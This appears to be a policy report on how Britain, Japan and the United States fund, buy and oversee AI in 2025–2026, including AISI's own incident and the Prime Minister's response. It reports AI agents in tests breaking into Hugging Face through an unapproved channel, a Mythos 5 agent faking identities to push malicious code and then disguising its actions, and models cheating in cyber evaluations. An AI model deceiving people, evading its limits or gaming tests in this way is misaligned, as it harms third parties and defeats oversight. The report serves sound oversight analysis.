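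South Korea's national plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has 12 strategic areas, including computing infrastructure, AI models, public services and defence. None has safety in its title. Government action in all of these areas could affect catastrophic risk, but the institute has six evaluators and could hardly review that action even if a minister asked it to.

Japan has come closest to the kind of order that Britain's summary table implied. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government promised to gather information on incidents, technical trends and evaluations in one place, and to use it to encourage ministries to "voluntarily inspect and review" their AI rules and guidelines. It also promised a way to feed J-AISI's test results into ministries' operations, and rules for public bodies that want to use AI agents.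 These rules are urgent because about 180,000 government employees already have access to the state's AI service.

If it works, a worrying test result could change how a Japanese ministry uses AI, which a report on developers alone would not do. But the reviews are voluntary, and a ministry that is proud of its new system has little reason to volunteer for one. The reviews also concern rules and guidelines rather than spending. In December 2025 the prime minister promised to put more than ¥1 trillion into AI, and the plan does not require any ministry to assess how that spending will affect the chance of a catastrophe.

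## 2025 and 2026: governments fund, build and buy AI

Japan's trillion-yen programme has counterparts in Britain and the United States. In 2025 both governments began building large public computing systems for AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer against a developer that wanted limits on military use. Each of these actions could change the chance of a catastrophe. Officials looked closely at economic returns, cyber security and the reliability of suppliers, but neither government appears to have published an assessment of whether its actions changed that chance.

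### Britain's public computing programme

In January 2025 the technology investor Matt Clifford completed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had commissioned. Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, Britain's group of public supercomputers for AI, at least twentyfold by 2030, so that it could train several AI models a year. Ministers accepted the recommendation.

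Six months later the government added the money, committing up to £2 billion by 2030 in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). Over £1 billion of this would expand the Research Resource, and up to £750 million would pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government says the Research Resource had 2 exaFLOPS of computing power in 2024 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second) and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. According to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), the Edinburgh building's frame was complete by September 2026. The government's AI hardware plan of June 2026 also included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) calls this a new allocation, but it matches the Edinburgh sum and the two may overlap.

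The Research Resource serves public researchers, universities and smaller companies, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that 43 universities ran 414 projects on the resource in its first phase. Clifford had wanted directors with considerable autonomy to give large amounts of computing to a few projects of national importance, because dividing it among many would achieve little.

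Ministers promised AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, dedicated access to the Research Resource. The ten-point plan at the front of the Roadmap gives no figure for either, and techUK asked for more detail. Their share matters because the system is growing fast. If safety researchers received 5% of the 420 exaFLOPS, they would have as much computing as the entire Research Resource had in 2025. If they received 0.5%, they would have 2.1 exaFLOPS, about what the whole system had in 2024.

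Clifford weighed the dangers of acting and not acting only in general terms. He said "the risks from underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed much greater than the risks of doing the opposite. That is a reasonable opinion for a country that fears missing out on a technology, but he compared lost growth with possible disasters without estimating either. He also proposed testing every part of the plan by asking whether it would help people "trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK". A project could pass that test even if it made a dangerous ability easier to obtain.

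Clifford's plan did recommend that the government keep expanding AISI and deal with the security risks of AI infrastructure. By January 2026, according to the government's progress update, DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had set up a research programme on secure AI computing. The programme's stated purpose is to keep Britain's data safe, but secure machines also make it harder to steal a dangerous model, so the work probably reduces catastrophic risk. The programme doesn't help officials decide which projects should run on the machines. Ministers had promised horizon scanning for AI safety in 2021, and Clifford revived the idea, but to find uses for AI in public services.

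The government spent £250 million on the first phase. The consultancy London Economics has since evaluated it for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), a new department that has taken over this work from DSIT. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", and around two-fifths of users told them that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report on public AI computing gave a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 spent. Salmon reports no findings about risk.

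The survey is weak evidence of what recipients of free computing would have done without it, because they can only guess. Unsuccessful applicants would provide better evidence, since they could report what they actually did. There were probably few of them at first, because the system had enough capacity to meet demand, but London Economics warned that demand was starting to look constrained as Sovereign AI gave computing to start-ups. Officials may therefore soon have more unsuccessful applicants to survey.

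A separate study by the consultancy Technopolis estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. Almost half of the users it surveyed had access to local or private clusters, and companies made heavy use of commercial cloud services. Universities depend more on the national machines, which supply just under a third of their computing. A start-up's project is therefore probably less likely than a university's to need the national machines. The survey over-represents people who already use national facilities, so companies' dependence on them may be even lower.

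The whole programme is also small compared with frontier computing. DSIT expected demand for computing at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, while the Research Resource grows 20-fold. If both figures are right, the Resource's capacity will fall 500-fold relative to frontier demand. Isambard-AI, its largest machine, fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking between November 2025 and November 2026. A programme of this size is unlikely to determine when the most capable models arrive.

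Its effect on catastrophic risk, whether good or bad, is more likely to come from individual projects. The Sovereign AI Unit gave computing power to a Cambridge model that simulates materials, and £8 million to OpenBind, which is building a dataset for drug discovery. A model limited to materials may be a safer substitute for a general one. OpenBind's data on how molecules bind to proteins will mainly help people find medicines, but could also help someone look for a toxin. An official with some training in chemistry could assess both projects in an afternoon or two, so the lack of a published assessment is harder to excuse.

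### The Genesis Mission

The United States began a more ambitious programme on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14363. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Energy Department leads the work. McKenzie (2025) reported that the programme aims to double the productivity and influence of American research within ten years.

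The department has to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and the federal government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers will use it to train AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents will test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The plans extend to robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments. Trump set most of the deadlines in days from the signing, which gives these dates:

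| Deadline | Task for the Energy Secretary |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing power available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments |
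| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Report to the president |

This is a far more exact instruction to build something than anything in Britain's 2021 strategy. Trump also set specific security requirements. The platform must meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cyber security. Outside partners must comply with export controls, and the department must vet users to the highest standard.

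These measures protect against thieves, spies and data leaks. That matters for catastrophic risk because a stolen biology model could help somebody make a weapon. But the measures would not show whether a properly vetted scientist, using the platform as intended, was about to produce a method for making a virus more dangerous.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) saw the order as a timely chance to modernise oversight of research that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 has since filled part of the gap, but it mostly exempts purely computational work such as training a model.

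The Energy Secretary must report each year on the platform's status, integration across laboratories, users, scientific results, partnerships with companies and any further powers it needs, but does not have to cover risk. The order also does not require the department to publish the report, so Congress and the public may not learn of a danger even if the secretary mentions one.

The Energy Department is better able than most to write such a section, because its weapons agency already runs classified tests of AI models and in 2023 President Biden told it to develop tools for spotting weapons threats in what models produce.

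Supporters of the Genesis order could answer that a document that starts a programme need not list every safeguard, and that the Energy Secretary can ask for a review. The programme may also reduce risk, because AI models built for one science can be safer than general ones, and faster progress in biotechnology could produce vaccines sooner. A review might well have come out in favour of the programme, and the department would also have learned from it which of the scientific challenges needed extra conditions before the robotic laboratories started work.

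### What American agencies must check before they use AI

The White House budget office sets rules for how federal agencies may use AI. In March 2024, under Biden, it told them to stop using AI that could affect people's safety or rights unless they assessed and tested it. On 3 April 2025, under Trump, it replaced those instructions with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept much of the older system.

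| | Memorandum of March 2024 | Memorandum of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered by the strictest rules | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline to comply | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Checks | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation, monitoring | Impact assessment with independent review, testing before use, monitoring |
| Protection for people affected | Notice, appeals, checks for discrimination, consultation with affected groups | Human oversight, appeals, feedback from users and the public |
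| National security systems | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the newer rules, AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Typical examples are systems that help decide who receives a benefit or a job, or that support a medical diagnosis. Agencies must consider the effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties in their assessment. They must also give people a way to challenge a decision.

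The rules cover some systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as AI that controls safety-critical parts of a power grid or a dam, which counts as high-impact. But each agency assesses one use at a time. Suppose 30 agencies adopt the same model to write software for their own systems. Each may correctly decide that its use is not high-impact, because an official checks the code and the model makes no decisions about anyone's rights. If the model makes the same hidden error in each agency's software, though, an attacker could break into all 30 agencies' systems. No agency has to assess these uses together, or ask whether its money and data are helping the developer build a more dangerous model.

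This choice of priorities is partly sensible, because wrongly refused benefits harm people now, while a catastrophe may never happen. The rules also build useful habits by requiring agencies to list their AI systems, test them and stop using those that fail. Agencies could apply the same habits to extreme risks if the budget office added a question about them. A companion memorandum on buying AI, also from April 2025, deals mainly with competition, control of data and the danger of depending on one supplier.

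### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Military systems largely fall outside these rules, so contract terms matter more for them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

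The government issued two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

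The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the managers of a software company. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, whatever its maker thinks of the operation. Models can suddenly become unavailable, as two did in June 2026 when Anthropic disabled them for every user, although the company was responding to an order from the government itself.

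There is also a good case for Anthropic's limits. A developer may know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, and an autonomous weapon can kill people by mistake before anybody intervenes. Existing surveillance law was largely written when the state lacked the staff to read everything it could collect, and AI removes that limit. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can also decline the contract and buy from somebody else, which is a much milder step than treating the supplier as a security threat.

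The judges had to decide whether the designations were lawful. Whether excluding Anthropic makes a catastrophe more or less likely is a separate question, and nobody seems to have published an answer. The direct effect may be small, because the Pentagon can buy models from Anthropic's competitors. The designations would then change which model the armed forces use more than what they use it for. Risk would rise if the replacement were less reliable or easier to misuse, and fall if it had better controls.

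The indirect effect could be larger, because other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that insists on limits, and some may decide not to ask for any. But the dispute was about permitted uses, not the technical safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. A company can give way on permitted uses and keep those safeguards, so the damage to safeguards in general need not be as great as the dispute suggests. The government could reduce the damage further by saying publicly that it will not penalise developers for such safeguards.

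Governments can also use their contracts to reward caution. In the Action Plan, Clifford suggested that British contracts set quality standards and require suppliers to evaluate performance. Ministers could go further and accept bids for large AI contracts only from developers that let AISI test their models before release. That would give AISI some leverage to get access to models without a new law. It would work only if the contracts were valuable enough, and a department might occasionally have to do without the best product. Britain buys much less than the Pentagon does, so the policy would probably work better if Britain agreed on such terms with other countries.

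### ARIA's chair and a job at Anthropic

The quality of a review of public spending on AI depends on how independent the reviewers are. This became a practical problem in Britain in September 2026. Clifford, who had written the Action Plan and advised the Prime Minister on AI, was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research. On 2 September, news broke that he was taking a senior role at Anthropic. He intended to remain ARIA's chair.

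Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research concerns or uses AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (staying out of particular decisions). Anthropic said ARIA's chair would recuse himself from any matters involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

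Clifford resigned before the government replied. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage.

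Clifford was to remain as ARIA's chair until 6 November while BIST began looking for a successor, and the department tightened the terms for this period. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might affect the wider AI sector and benefit Anthropic disproportionately. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these safeguards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that ARIA licenses Anthropic's technology.

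McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. Recusal works well for a single grant, but less well for a chair, who helps choose an agency's priorities, when the conflict concerns a technology that affects most of those priorities.

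The government's assessment, as McDonald describes it, dealt with unfair advantage. The same kind of conflict could distort a judgement about catastrophic risk. Someone working for a frontier developer may find it harder to recommend stopping research that the developer would welcome, or may be too ready to see danger in a competitor's project. There is no evidence that Clifford did either. But a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, as AISI found when it recruited from the companies whose models it tests. A practical compromise is to require a minimum number of reviewers without conflicts, as the American pathogen rules do.

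In May, a member of Parliament had raised a similar issue, asking about conflicts of interest in the choice of Suzanne Ashman, a venture capital investor, to run the Sovereign AI Fund. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, replied that the appointment had followed a three-month competition. Even if a competition finds the best candidate, that person's outside interests still need managing.

### Is national AI capability a protection?

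Ministers could reply to much of this that building AI at home is itself a safety measure, because the countries that build the systems will decide how they behave, including how safe they are, and other countries will have to accept those decisions. Clifford wrote that having national champions at the frontier might become "a critical pillar" of national and economic security by the end of the decade. He called investment in advanced AI an asymmetric bet, because Britain would gain something even if progress slowed and would lose a great deal by staying out if progress continued.

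Decisions in Washington strengthened this argument in 2026 by cutting off British users from two Anthropic models in June and AISI from new models in September. The Commons science committee's July 2026 report on Britain's dependence on foreign technology also supports the argument. A government with its own computing can keep critical services running during such a cutoff, which was one of Clifford's reasons for public ownership.

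The reply is that every government can make the same argument, so each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend more. In the Roadmap, DSIT described "a global race" and pointed to the billions that the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had committed. Four months later Trump justified the Genesis Mission by saying America was in a race for dominance. If they all go faster, none gains much of a lead, and safety researchers everywhere have less time. A state that owns shares in a national champion also has a financial reason not to restrain it.

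Britain's ministers do not seem to want an all-out race. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in January 2026 that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. They also could not win one with public money. DSIT put the big cloud companies' spending on computing at over $300 billion in 2025, compared with up to £2 billion of British public money by 2030.

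The security argument is strongest for computing that lets AISI test models, or lets a hospital keep using an open-weight model for cyber defence after a foreign supplier cuts it off. Neither requires Britain to develop more powerful AI than already exists. The argument is much weaker for a company that wants to build a frontier model, because the company would add to competition and could lose control of its system. Ministers have put AISI's computing and support for AI companies into the same programme, so they can easily defend subsidising a start-up with an argument that supports a backup system for hospitals instead.

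## 2026: what Britain's expertise achieved when incidents came

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations during tests, and an attack apparently carried out with AI tools forced a British ministry to take services offline. These events tested whether the expertise Britain had built at AISI would change what ministers did.

The incidents came at a time of new leadership in government and at AISI. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began attending Cabinet. By September AISI had a new director, Henry de Zoete. At the end of that month, Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, which had linked AISI to Downing Street. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She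 stayed on as AISI's vice-chair, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

### Questions after the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan what the break-in meant for Britain's approach to AI safety. She asked whether companies had to report such incidents and how confident ministers were in developers' own testing. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new laws.

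Onwurah's questions exposed a gap in the British system. AISI mostly tests finished or nearly finished models, and only when the developer offers them. The agents had done their damage before that stage, after getting round their limits by communicating through a message board OpenAI had not approved. AISI had no legal right to know about any of this. By the time Onwurah wrote, AISI had also disclosed an incident of its own.

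### AISI's own incident

In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test comparing an old practice network with a new one. The testers ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two networks, asking each agent to solve a security challenge.

To test the models at their most capable, AISI gave them access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. It also switched off the filters developers use to block harmful cyber activity, which it can do as a trusted testing partner.

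In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond their task. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, created several fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

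| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with one in twelve overall. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because some agents built on what earlier ones had done. Mistakes in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

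AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the whole internet was part of an exercise, the incident shows bad judgement about its surroundings more than a willingness to deceive, though the maintainer would have been in the same danger either way.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the agents went unchecked for up to three days. The team found the traffic through general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran.

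### A test is also a public-sector action

Governments test AI to reduce risk, but a test can also endanger people. AISI was running versions of the models that were unavailable to customers, with the filters off and with internet access, when an agent tried to deceive the maintainer. That attempt would not have happened without the test.

AISI looks better when we consider what would have happened elsewhere without it. Several developers had similar incidents in 2026, so somebody would probably have discovered this behaviour anyway, perhaps at a company with less reason to publish it. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were stunts to show off the power of developers' new tools. That suspicion is harder to apply to AISI, because it has no model to sell and its report embarrassed the institute as well as the companies.

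The mistake that matters most for other public bodies was AISI's failure to review an old decision. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists research of its own that contained warning signs. In April AISI reported that an agent inside a closed test environment had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

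AISI's staff knew a great deal about how models misbehave but did not apply that knowledge to their own test in time. A ministry that knows far less about AI could easily make the same error when running a computing programme. A rule that certain findings automatically reopen earlier decisions would have helped, because the review would not have depended on a busy team remembering to look back.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had completed a first phase of security work with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. In general terms, AISI now restricts what agents can reach online, monitors tests as they run, and designs them assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions.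 Staff must justify internet access rather than allow it by default.

Because of the pause, AISI learned less about the most dangerous abilities for about two months while the models kept improving. But it used some of that time well. Within two months, it had turned the accident into a simulated test that it could repeat without involving real maintainers. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attempted the same kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

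AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. An outside reviewer is better than none, but METR was already a partner of AISI's predecessor in 2023 and belongs to the same small field. A second reviewer from another dangerous industry, such as chemicals or aviation, might notice habits that all AI testers share.

### What ministers had already decided by October

On 12 October Narayan announced security measures in a speech at Imperial College London. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that three ministers would lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. Officials had already used such models to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, and had then repaired them. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

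This is one of the clearest cases of a government using AI to reduce risk. The state owns the systems and can repair a flaw before anyone outside learns of it, so the defender benefits first. The main danger is that departments find flaws faster than they can fix them, leaving a long list of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

Narayan also said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry would develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. The government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including through reporting of serious incidents and near misses. This partly answered Onwurah, although officials still had to work out many details.

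Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the law's results would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how it defines an incident. She added that nobody can report what they have not noticed, citing an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to come to light. AISI's own incident in July also went unnoticed for three days. It is unclear whether the new duty would apply to AISI, which reported its incident without being legally required to.

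### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, set out the growing risks in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham published the letter the next day, after quoting it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

Its argument, quoted at length by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, begins with AI companies' use of AI to build their next models, which evidence suggests is speeding up development. The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They concluded that if both remain true, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but said they were highly uncertain about this. They were also uncertain how far AI research would be automated, and whether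 AI could ever build better AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

One piece of evidence was the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete without human help. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time for this length had fallen from eight months to under five by February, and that the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Doubling every five months means growing 5.3-fold in a year.

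That is good evidence that hacking ability is growing quickly, though AISI describes the set of tasks as narrow. It is weaker evidence for the letter's main concern, because a model can become much better at attacking networks without becoming much better at designing AI. To judge how good models are at designing AI, officials would need to know how much of a developer's research is now done by AI and whether the time between new models is shrinking, and the companies have most of that information.

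The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. This is a reason to prepare before there is proof, but it also makes the warning hard to check, because a lack of evidence could mean either that there is no danger or that it is too early to see it. Ministers who take the warning seriously should therefore decide in advance which partial signs would lead them to act and which would reassure them.

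The advice lost some of its caution as it was repeated. Burnham read out the sentence in which the directors said how uncertain they were, but he also told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributed to the letter a statement that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham makes that remark in his own words between two quotations from the letter. The error is small, but it meant that a politician's impression was reported as an expert finding within hours.

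Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The number of attacks may have grown less sharply than the number of reports, since reports can also rise when victims become more alert or investigators classify attacks differently.

### What the letter changed

Within a day of the letter's date, Burnham announced the Cabinet committee on AI and proposed four principles for an international agreement:

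- People should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On the third principle, he suggested to MPs that the experts might work inside AI companies.

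Much of what the government described that day had begun before the letter or had another cause.

| Measure mentioned on 30 November | First announced | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | 30 November | AISI's advice and talks with developers |
| Four principles | 30 November | AISI's advice and talks with developers, with Parliament's work in the background |
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | September | Earlier policy |
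| International standards drafted by AISI | Work announced in September and October | Earlier policy |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | By 12 October | Earlier policy |
| £500 million for testing and cyber defence | The Budget | Earlier policy |
| Reviews of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and of all departments' cyber defences | After the attack in late November | The attack |

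The letter was probably not the only cause of the first two measures either. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. He told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. A Prime Minister can hardly plan a Cabinet committee and an international agreement between Sunday and Monday afternoon. The letter more likely supported a decision he had nearly made, and gave him something to publish.

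Public pressure had been growing too. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI was gambling with people's lives. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded by calling for a multinational treaty.

AISI may still have made an important difference. Burnham had also drawn on conversations with the institute over the preceding days, so its influence did not depend on a single letter. Without AISI, he would have depended mainly on the companies to tell him how dangerous their products were becoming. The companies may have been sincere, but they have an interest in how governments respond. AISI could use its own tests to confirm part of what they told him, and say how confident it was.

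The Prime Minister's Office stated that the Budget's £500 million would go towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office gave no breakdown, so nobody outside government can say how much will reach AISI. Even a tenth would be £50 million, nearly as much as the £60 million a year that DSIT had planned for the institute. But if a council spends its share on replacing old computers, that will improve its security without adding to the state's understanding of frontier AI.

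The Cabinet committee could prove the most useful of the new measures. A committee chaired by the Prime Minister can call in the departments that fund, buy and regulate AI, which AISI cannot do. The government wants it to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage the technology safely, but has given it no rule for choosing between these aims. Ministers gave officials the same two aims in 2021, also without such a rule. Burnham's four principles mostly concern developers, so the committee would have to decide for itself to examine public spending.

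The timetable for the international plan is slow compared with the pace of AI progress that AISI has measured. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders met in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about fivefold by then. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which would at least give governments something to discuss sooner.

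### Should AISI be able to compel companies?

AISI still depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. By October, calls for regulation had grown loud enough that Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

One argument for legal powers is that another government can take the access away, as the White House did for 17 days in September and October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged position for granted. But the episode supports a new law less strongly than it first appears to, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and a British law would have left them to choose between two governments. Britain's strongest threat would have been to keep their models off the British market, which would also have hurt the hospitals and businesses that use them.

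The events inside companies provide a better argument. AISI wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, while developers were still building their systems, and the November letter was about the same stage. A test shortly before release comes too late to catch an agent that escapes during training, or to show that a company's research has begun to speed up sharply. Companies may volunteer such information, but they have the least reason to share the most alarming parts of it.

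Voluntary openness also lets companies decide what the public sees. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but without a right to see the original, neither Parliament nor AISI can tell which ones do. Byrne, whose Business and Trade Committee had published a report on AI safety in mid-November, said that Burnham's principles on control, openness and independent checks echoed many of the report's own. He then asked whether the companies would go along with them, which is a fair question because no law backs the principles.

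There is a serious case for keeping cooperation voluntary, because it has given the AI Security Institute (AISI) access that a law might not. Companies let AISI switch off their filters, and in July it published early lessons from attempts to defeat the systems companies use to monitor their own AI. AISI says its partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data and joint publications. A company that feared a fine for every flaw might send lawyers to meetings with AISI and hand over only what the law required.

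Another advantage is speed, because AISI can change a test as soon as a model gains a new ability, while a legal definition of a frontier model may take years to amend. Narayan has defended the approach by pointing to the flaws that testers and developers find and fix together before many people use a system. AISI found flaws in GPT-5 before its release, which supports his argument. AISI has also distanced itself from regulation, saying in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards.

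Trust and speed are good reasons not to let AISI's testers impose fines, but they are weaker reasons for the state as a whole to have no powers. Parliament could keep testing voluntary and let a minister or a separate regulator demand information or access to a model when a company refuses. The EU's AI Office already works in roughly this order, starting with requests and using its legal powers if the answers are inadequate. Companies would have a reason to keep cooperating with AISI, because refusing would expose them to these demands.

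A duty to report incidents is a sensible first step, and ministers have already promised one. It would give the government information about the stage of development that AISI sees least, and a company could comply without handing over a model. A power to delay releases is harder to design, because officials would need to decide how much danger justifies a delay and who bears the losses if they are wrong. AISI's evidence would be essential, but its testers should probably not make the decision themselves, because after blocking a model they would find it awkward to report that it was safer than they had thought.

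Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent testers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and study ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

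These jobs would be useful whatever happens to access, but they could not replace it. Without developers' help, AISI could test a closed model only after release and with its filters on. It could examine open-weight models more freely, but in 2026 it found that the leading ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the length of cyber tasks that models can manage doubling every five months, the newest closed models would already manage tasks about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as the leading open-weight models could.

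### Parliament's trouble getting a meeting

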